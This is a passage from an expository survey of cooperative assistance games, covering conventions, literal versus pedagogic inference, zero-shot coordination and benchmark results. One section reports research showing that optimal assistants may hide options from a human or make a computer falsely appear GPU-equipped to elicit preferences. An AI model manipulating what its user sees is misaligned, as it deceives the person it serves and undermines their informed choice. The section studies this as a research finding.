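The human may not need to compute a belief. Nayyar and Teneketzis show that the common observations determine the past rules, so someone could work out the plan in advance and give the human a table that lists an action for every shared history and every $\theta$. If nothing random happens and the plan doesn't randomise, the robot's replies are predictable, and a cook who wants a sandwich could learn just the list of ingredients to take.

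This objection is correct but incomplete. The human must act as the plan requires, and can do so without understanding probabilities. But the table must come from the same plan that the robot uses, and someone must have calculated that plan for the right prior. If the prior changes, the table may have to change too. In games with random events, the table also needs an entry for every possible sequence of events.

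A fixed convention is the simplest table. If a nod always means tea, nobody needs to know $p$. At $p = 0.4$ this scores 0.94, while the best rule scores 0.96, and the convention is never more than 0.1 below the optimum at any $p$. A misunderstanding at $p = 0.4$ lowers the score by 1.02, so if more than about one person in fifty misjudged which drink was likelier, the fixed convention would score better on average than a plan that adapts to $p$. A plan that is optimal under perfect coordination can therefore be a poor choice for real users.

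The robot could also announce its belief. If it displayed "tea: 60%", the person would no longer have to guess which prior it was using. They would still have to work out that a nod should mean tea, and a display of "tea: 50%" wouldn't settle the tie. The robot would help more by announcing how it will respond: "I'll bring tea unless you wave." The person then doesn't need to know the prior or the robot's belief.

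Such announcements work well when the plan is short. In the kitchen with three ingredients, the human has four possible actions at each step, so a complete robot plan for three steps contains $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ actions. For ten steps it contains 349,525. The robot could announce only its next action, but to choose well now, the human may need to know how the robot would respond to the human's later actions. The kitchen game also assumes that people can't easily tell the robot what they want, since otherwise they wouldn't need gestures.

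A third objection rests on the fact that the human already wants to do what the plan requires. If the robot serves coffee after a wave and tea after a nod, a coffee drinker gets 0.9 by waving and 0 by nodding, while a tea drinker gets −0.1 by waving and 1 by nodding. This holds for optimal plans in general, because Malik and colleagues' modified update picks the human's best action for each $\theta$, given the robot's plan.

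Nobody therefore has to reward or force the human to comply, so long as the game describes their costs and goals correctly. But the human may not know the robot's plan, and then a designer can help by explaining it, where stronger incentives wouldn't. This ignorance can sustain itself, because a person who thinks the robot always serves tea has no reason to wave, and a robot that never sees a wave does no worse by always serving tea. This pair of strategies scores 0.60 and is person-by-person optimal, even though the pair that scores 0.96 would be better for both.

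Repeated play could supply the missing knowledge. For games of the same form as the tea and coffee game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that let the human and the assistant learn near-optimal policies over many rounds without a central planner. The algorithms cover the human's learning as well as the assistant's, so the guarantee again depends partly on how the human behaves.

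### When the robot has private observations

In the assistance games so far, the human sees everything the robot sees and can in principle compute its belief. This is no longer true if the robot has a camera, database or sensor that the human can't check. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In its version, the human alone knows $\theta$, but both sides can receive private observations of the world. The game is then as general as a two-agent Dec-POMDP, and finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard.

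In a variant of the tea-and-coffee game, $p$ is 0.5 and the person and the robot have agreed that a nod means tea. The robot also has a private clue about which drink the person wants, and the clue is right four times out of five. The robot's belief that the person wants tea is therefore either 0.8 or 0.2, and the person can't tell which.

The robot should choose its interpretation from the common-information belief, which is still 0.5, and stick to the agreed meaning of a nod. This gives a score of 0.95. The clue adds nothing here, because the gesture already reveals the drink. If the robot used its own belief to interpret the nod, it would sometimes read it as coffee. It would then serve the right drink only when the clue pointed to tea, which happens half the time, and the score would be 0.45. If the robot could show the person the clue before they gestured, they could nod for the drink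 it pointed to and raise the score to 0.98.

Such games are harder for the human, who must allow for everything the assistant might have seen. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can still form calibrated beliefs about the world. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, it is enough for the human to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes. A calibrated probability distribution over the assistant's possible policies is also enough. In each case the human has enough information to form these beliefs, but the calculation may still be too difficult.

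In some games the assistant can make the human's part easy. In one of the paper's examples, a human wants to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics processors. Only some of its ten versions are available, and some of those don't work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones work. It can't tell the human, but it can hide versions from the list the human sees. The best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. The human can then install any version on the list without knowing anything about the assistant's plan.

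Emmons and colleagues call an action like this observation interference, because it gives the human less information about which versions are available than an otherwise equivalent action would. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies includes such actions. Whether the human loses information overall depends on what they know about the assistant. A human who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the list which ones are compatible, while one who doesn't know why versions are missing just sees a shorter list. If we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy rather than by single actions, there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere.

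But such a pair may require strange behaviour from the human. In another example, a human chooses between two computers on a cluster, and the assistant must later choose one on the human's behalf. The human cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. If both computers on offer are built for CPUs, a natural choice reveals only the preferred brand. The human could instead use the choice as a code, picking the first computer to signal "I prefer GPUs" and the second to signal "I prefer CPUs". This would be optimal if both sides had agreed on the code, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that a human would ignore their immediate preferences.

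The assistant can also learn the preference by making one of the two computers look as if it were built for GPUs. The human then chooses naturally and reveals the preference, but has been misled about the options. Every optimal pair in this game involves either an unnatural human policy or interference by the assistant. A free channel from the assistant to the human doesn't change this, because the human is the one with something to communicate. With free channels in both directions, neither the unnatural policy nor the interference is necessary. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes time and effort, and that humans and assistants won't always understand each other.

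The example shows a risk in designing the robot around what people naturally do. A robot that can't rely on the human to follow a convention may score best by manipulating what the human sees. A designer who wants to prevent the manipulation may have to accept a lower score or give the human a better way to express their preferences.

### Which of the good pairs?

The main limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper, is that the reduction assumes one can program both the human and the robot to follow a set policy. They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that the computed policies might still help train people to be better teachers. They leave for future work how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other, and how to choose among several optimal pairs.

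Garrido-Merchán calls this second problem the equilibrium-selection gap. The reduction to a central planner preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal action each agent will pick. In an example with two agents who score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise, one training run may settle on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1". Both runs score perfectly, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. High scores with the original partner don't reveal this problem, so Garrido-Merchán recommends also pairing agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play.

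The tea-and-coffee game at $p = 0.5$ behaves the same way. If the person and the robot each pick one of the two conventions at random, they match half the time and score 0.45 on average. If the person always nods and the robot guesses, they score 0.50. Without a way to agree on a convention, the two are better off not signalling, although perfect coordination would give them 0.95.

Learning doesn't necessarily lead to the best convention either. Garrido-Merchán analyses a coordination game with two equilibria, worth 4 and 3, in which agents learn independently and occasionally make random choices. As these random choices become rarer, the agents almost always end up at the equilibrium worth 3, with a probability of 0.99995. They settle on this worse equilibrium because it is safer for an agent who isn't sure what the other will do.

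*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers a way to reach a good pair without prior agreement. It starts with a human who acts as if alone, then works out how a robot would interpret that behaviour, and then how a human would act to inform such a robot. The actual robot assumes it is dealing with this last human. The paper proves that this single round of reasoning reaches an optimal pair for a certain class of games. It works in the building-block example because a block at the side is already somewhat better evidence for shape A than for shape B, and a human who wants to inform the robot can use that difference.

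In the tea-and-coffee game, the same reasoning does not help. A person acting as if alone has no reason to wave for either drink, so neither gesture is evidence of what they want. The robot therefore serves the more likely drink whichever gesture it sees. A person who anticipates this always nods, and at $p = 0.6$ the score stays at 0.60. Reasoning about each other can sharpen an existing difference in meaning, but here the person and the robot would first have to agree on what a wave means.

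## When people do not play the assigned rule

When the human departs from the plan, the team's loss depends heavily on the kind of departure. In simulations, a human who is trying to inform the robot can slip occasionally with little harm, but a human who acts as if alone lowers the team's success rate a lot, whatever the robot expects. Researchers disagree about whether a robot should assume that people are trying to inform it. Playing many rounds together or agreeing on conventions beforehand can recover part of the loss. AI systems from 2026 coordinate with unfamiliar partners far better than earlier methods did.

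### A human who makes mistakes

In 2018, Malik and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human always takes the best action. Their planner fixes the robot's plan first, so it can calculate $Q(\theta,a^H)$, the team's expected reward if the human wants $\theta$ and takes the action $a^H$ now. The human then picks each action with probability

$$\pi(a^H \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(\theta,a^H)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(\theta,a)}},$$

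and the planner averages over the human's actions where it previously took the maximum. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the human chooses well. If one action is worth 1 and the only other is worth 0, the human picks the better one 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time when $\beta = 5$. The computation takes no longer than before.

This human still knows the robot's plan, because $Q$ includes the robot's future reactions. The model therefore covers slips but not ignorance of the plan. To test the effect of this ignorance, Malik and colleagues also simulated humans who cook as if alone. Suppose the robot starts with meat and the human wants either a sandwich or soup. A pedagogic human, who chooses actions partly to inform the robot, takes tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. They don't take bread because both meals need it, so it wouldn't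 show the robot which one they want. For someone cooking alone, waiting wastes a turn. A solo cook picks at random among the ingredients that suit the recipe, which often leaves the robot unsure which meal they want.

The table gives the percentage of games in which the team made the right meal, with four recipes and three ingredients. Each column is for a robot trained to expect one kind of human.

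| Actual human | Expects a perfect teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a perfect solo cook | Expects a noisy solo cook | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Solo cook, no mistakes | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Solo cook, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |

The human's behaviour matters much more here than the robot's expectations. The averages for the different humans (the table's rows) range from 41% to 94%, while those for the four robots range from 66% to 77%. Noise lowers the average by three percentage points for a pedagogic human and by almost thirty for a solo cook. A follow-up with ten kinds of human, some biased towards waiting, gave similar results.

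Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot to test whether real people teach in this way, with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. Each played two-step cooking games with two to five recipes, once with a robot trained on the cooperative game and once with a robot that expected a solo cook. Across all games, the first robot's advantage was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). The first robot did clearly better with five recipes but about the same with fewer. Ten participants preferred it and nine found it easier to work with. But the participants knew which robot was the "student" that expected teaching, which may have influenced both their play and their ratings. Many reported behaving similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

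The robot can also expect too much rationality. In a 2016 grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human teach the robot as well as it could, and varied a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human's path to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At $\lambda = 0$ the robot expects random movement and learns nothing from any path. At very high values it expects only the best path for each reward function. Many reward functions share the same best path, so the human cannot show the robot which one is true.

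### Should a robot read people literally?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot does more damage by wrongly assuming that a person is literal or by wrongly assuming that the person is pedagogic. A literal human pursues the goal directly, while a pedagogic human tries to inform a literal robot. A literal robot expects a literal human, and a pragmatic robot expects a pedagogic one.

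In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed, and both routes are equally short. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, whereas a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot that started from even odds believes with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3$ that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot is certain that it is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was literal.

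Write $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal human and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot, and $U_{ij}$ for the team's payoff when $H_i$ plays with $R_j$. Milli and Dragan prove that in every game with a shared payoff,

$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}.$$

Each inequality takes one step to prove. $R_1$ is the best reply to $H_1$, so replacing it with $R_0$ can't help. $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with the literal robot $R_0$, because $H_1$ adapts to that robot. $R_0$ is the best reply to $H_0$, so replacing it can't help either. The proof doesn't require the human to be fully rational, only to do no worse at the second level than at the first.

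A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The literal robot also has the better worst case. But the ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so we can't use it to tell which robot does better on average with a mix of literal and pedagogic humans.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The participants moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. In half of the design, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch them and that its points would be added to their own. Each robot then inferred the reward function from a demonstration.

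The pragmatic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers. With real people, the literal robot was more accurate in both conditions, although its lead among people trying to teach was not significant. One reason is that some of those trying to teach didn't behave as the pedagogic model predicts. That model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who played only for themselves. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the mixture doesn't capture.

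Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with two goals and three actions. In their data, people with the first goal take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with the second goal take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model predicts exactly these proportions. Another wrongly predicts action 2 two thirds of the time for the second goal. If the robot starts from even odds, the accurate model leaves it at even odds after action 2, while the inaccurate one correctly favours the second goal by two to one. The probability that the robot assigns to the true goals in all nine cases is $1/8$ with the accurate model and $4/27$, or about 0.148, with the other. (The paper prints a slightly different power for the second figure, which would reverse the result and is probably a misprint.)

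The accurate model loses in this example because the starting odds are even, although the second goal is twice as common in the data. With the right starting odds it would win. The general warning still holds, since a model can predict many details of behaviour unrelated to the goal and still be poor at telling goals apart.

### The ceiling on literal inference

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that literal reading limits what the robot can learn from an action, however rational the human is. Suppose an action is one of $k$ equally good actions for goal A and one of $m$ equally good actions for goal B. A literal robot expects a perfectly rational human to take it with probability $1/k$ in the first case and $1/m$ in the second. If the robot's belief in A was $b$, its new belief is

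$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{mb}{mb + k(1-b)}.$$

In the block-building example, the human adds one block and then the robot adds one. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Placing a block at the side is the only good first move for A and one of two good first moves for B, so $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, which gives the $2b/(1+b)$ found earlier. The walker on the pavement is the same case, with "grass is forbidden" in place of A. The caution that Milli and Dragan value is an obstacle here.

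If $b < 1/3$, the new belief stays below one half, so the robot builds B whichever block the human places first. Playing more carefully doesn't help, because the formula already assumes the human is perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fisac remove the ceiling with four levels of reasoning.

1. H0 is a human who pursues the goal as if alone.
2. R1 is a robot that expects H0, updates its belief accordingly and usually picks the best response, but sometimes slips.
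3. H2 is a human who picks the action with the highest expected value given how R1 would respond.
4. R3 is the actual robot. It interprets the real human's action as H2's and responds as well as possible.

To value an action, H2 and R3 assume that the robot will know the goal from the next step on.

As a numerical example, suppose $b = 0.1$, each correctly placed block scores 1 point and each wrong one $-1$, and R1 chooses by the same exponential formula as before with $\beta = 1$. After a block at the side, R1's belief in A is only 0.18, but it slips and chooses the side with probability 0.22. After a block on top, it is certain of B and slips with probability 0.12. This gives the following values for H2:

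| H2 wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.56 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore goes to the side for A and on top for B, so R3 can infer the goal from a single block. If R1 never slipped, both first moves would lead to shape B, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either and its move would no longer reveal the goal.

For B, the two values differ by only 0.2, so R3 can rely on the signal only if the human reliably notices small differences. By the paper's formulas, a human with $\beta = 10$ picks the better move for B 88% of the time. After a block at the side, R3's belief in A is then 0.48, and R3 still builds B. With $\beta = 20$, the belief is 0.86.

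One round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. First, no action may be best for H2 under more than one goal. Second, after any of these best actions, a robot that knew the goal must still be able to reach the highest possible value. The team then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the best any pair of policies can do. Lazarski and Fisac call games that meet both conditions action-separable. Their algorithm checks the conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions.

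The conditions are restrictive because they require at least as many human actions as goals and no penalty for signalling, which rules out the game where waving for coffee is penalised. The evidence so far is also purely computational. In the block game, the pragmatic robot's belief in A approaches certainty as the human becomes more rational, even from a prior of 0.01, while the literal robot's belief stays below 0.02.

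### What people do and what they could do

The block game satisfies Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The table gives the team's average score out of 2 when the robot's prior is correct and humans make no mistakes.

| Pair | Prior for A is 0.1 | Prior for A is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Literal robot, either human | 1.8 | 1.4 |
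| Pragmatic robot, literal human | 1.1 | 1.3 |

At a prior of 0.1, the pragmatic robot is better on average only if more than 78% of people are pedagogic. At a prior of 0.3, 14% is enough. Above one third, both robots act the same way. So no assumption is safer in every sense, and a designer needs to know what share of users are pedagogic and the robot's prior for the goals they might have.

The averages don't show who bears the loss. With the literal robot and a prior below one third, people who want A never get it. The pragmatic robot always puts its block at the side, so the human's block alone decides the shape. A literal human who wants B will get A half the time, but can avoid this by starting on top. Lazarski and Fisac value this control, which they call corrigibility, and argue that it matters even if the robot's model of people is inaccurate. Milli and Dragan measure how well the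 robot does with people as they behave now. That measure seems right for a machine that someone uses once. A regular user could learn after a few wrong shapes that the first block decides the shape, and would then be better off with the pragmatic robot.

A robot could also try to infer which kind of human it is working with. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026), a robot calculates in advance how humans at several levels of reasoning would steer a shared system. During operation, it estimates the probability of each level by comparing the system's actual movement with each prediction, giving recent errors more weight. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all levels. In simulations, this led to lower accumulated costs than responding only to the likeliest level or averaging the robot's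 stored policies. However, the robot and the human both know the task in this setting. In an assistance game, the robot would have to infer the human's goal and level of reasoning from the same actions, and an unexpected action could be evidence about either.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

If the human and the assistant play the same game many times, they can learn a convention. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with $T$ rounds. In each round the human sees a preference $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The preference may change between rounds, but not in reaction to earlier play. Unlike the robot in a CIRL game, the assistant sees the reward after each round.

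They measure success by assistance regret. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the team actually received in round $t$. The first term is a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same preferences. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

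Their algorithms achieve this for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. An assistant's policy is in effect a menu that pairs each human action with one response, and the human picks the best pair for the current preference. Adding a pair helps less when the menu already has good ones. For problems with such diminishing returns, efficient methods can guarantee this fraction of the optimum even though there are exponentially many menus. The hardness result mentioned earlier rules out slowly growing regret for any larger fraction, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. This limit applies to the worst case, so particular games may be easier.

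The human's algorithm computes a good pair of policies from all past preferences and plays the human half. The assistant can't see the preferences, so it runs a separate learning process for each human action and learns from the rewards which response works. It has to relearn its responses whenever the human changes policy, so the human's algorithm changes policy only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. With $p$ policy changes, the assistant loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$ in total, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game.

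The loss falls to about $T^{1/2}$ if the two agree beforehand on a code that translates strings of human actions into assistant policies. The human can then spell out each new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then to bring the average shortfall down to 0.01 per round, these algorithms need $10^8$ rounds without the code and $10^4$ with it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reach $T^{1/2}$ without a code. The guarantee applies to a human who follows a program, since real people would be unlikely to recompute a joint policy from their whole history of preferences.

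### Partners who have never met

Strangers have no shared code and few rounds in which to learn one. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination and usually test a method for it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

Suppose two strangers score only if they enter the same one of five doors. Four identical white doors are worth 10 and a red one is worth 8. Agents that train with copies of themselves will settle on one of the white doors and score 10. But agents from separate training runs will match only a quarter of the time and average 2.5. They would do better to choose the red door, which would score them 8.

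Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method that finds such solutions. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the team's expected score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a swap of two white doors. A preference for a particular white door scores only 2.5 under this objective, so the agents learn to take the red one. In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that the resulting agents could play with other AI agents and with people. The designer has to supply the list of symmetries, however.

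Ties are still a problem. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can have several incompatible best solutions and doesn't choose between them consistently. They added a tie-breaking rule that makes the method optimal for agents who share an algorithm but no labels for actions and observations. They also pointed out that strangers have no prior agreement on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

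Pairing agents from separate runs of one program does not fully test how they play with strangers, because independent teams would write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the details of the program in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They trained 176 agents with 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game with face-down cards, and kept the 11 versions that played well with themselves. Agents from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, so programming details made no real difference, at least for this method and game. The study did not test partners who don't use Other-Play, such as humans.

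A different approach has since beaten these scores. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues asked large language models to write a player as a computer program (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). They gave the models the rules and told them the program would play with independently written partners, but let them test it only against itself. The table compares the results with published scores for older methods. The figures for Overcooked V2, a video game about cooking together, are averages over six kitchen layouts, and the Yokai figures are for games with nine cards and perfect memory.

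| Method | Overcooked V2, same run | Overcooked V2, separate runs | Yokai, same run | Yokai, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Programs written by the two newest models do almost as well with a partner from a separate run as with one from the same run. Chirra and colleagues report that programs by different companies' models were compatible too, so the result is probably not just due to runs of one model sharing its habits. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six kitchen layouts. The programs also formed conventions during the game in the layouts that require it.

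In Hanabi, human players often agree in advance on how to read hints. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written set of such conventions in ordinary language. The resulting programs did better than earlier zero-shot methods when playing with a bot that follows the same conventions, but scored lower than the best of those methods when playing with each other. A hybrid that trained through self-play while staying close to the written program's moves removed most of this weakness. It also achieved the best scores so far with the stand-ins for human players that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built from more than 100,000 games between people for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. The written conventions serve as a code agreed beforehand, in a form that people already use. It is still unclear how well these programs play with actual people, because imitations of human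 players may lack some of their quirks and their ability to adapt.

Some partners depart from a plan because they physically cannot follow it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, simulated a robot with a hidden fault, such as a joint that moves only slowly, which has to carry an object with a helper. The helper first watches the faulty robot carry objects with a healthy robot, then takes the healthy robot's place on a new route with obstacles. The helper works out which fault best explains the movements of both robots, since the healthy robot often compensates for the faulty one's limits.

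| Task with obstacles | Ignores the fault | Infers the fault | Knows the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 51.9% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Two fixed robot arms | 0.0% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Two mobile robot arms | 25.9% | 63.0% | 70.4% |

After eight demonstrations, the helper succeeded almost as often as one that knew the fault from the start. But the helper that learned from demonstrations had a list of the possible faults and an accurate model of how both robots choose their movements. A designer would have neither for a human partner.
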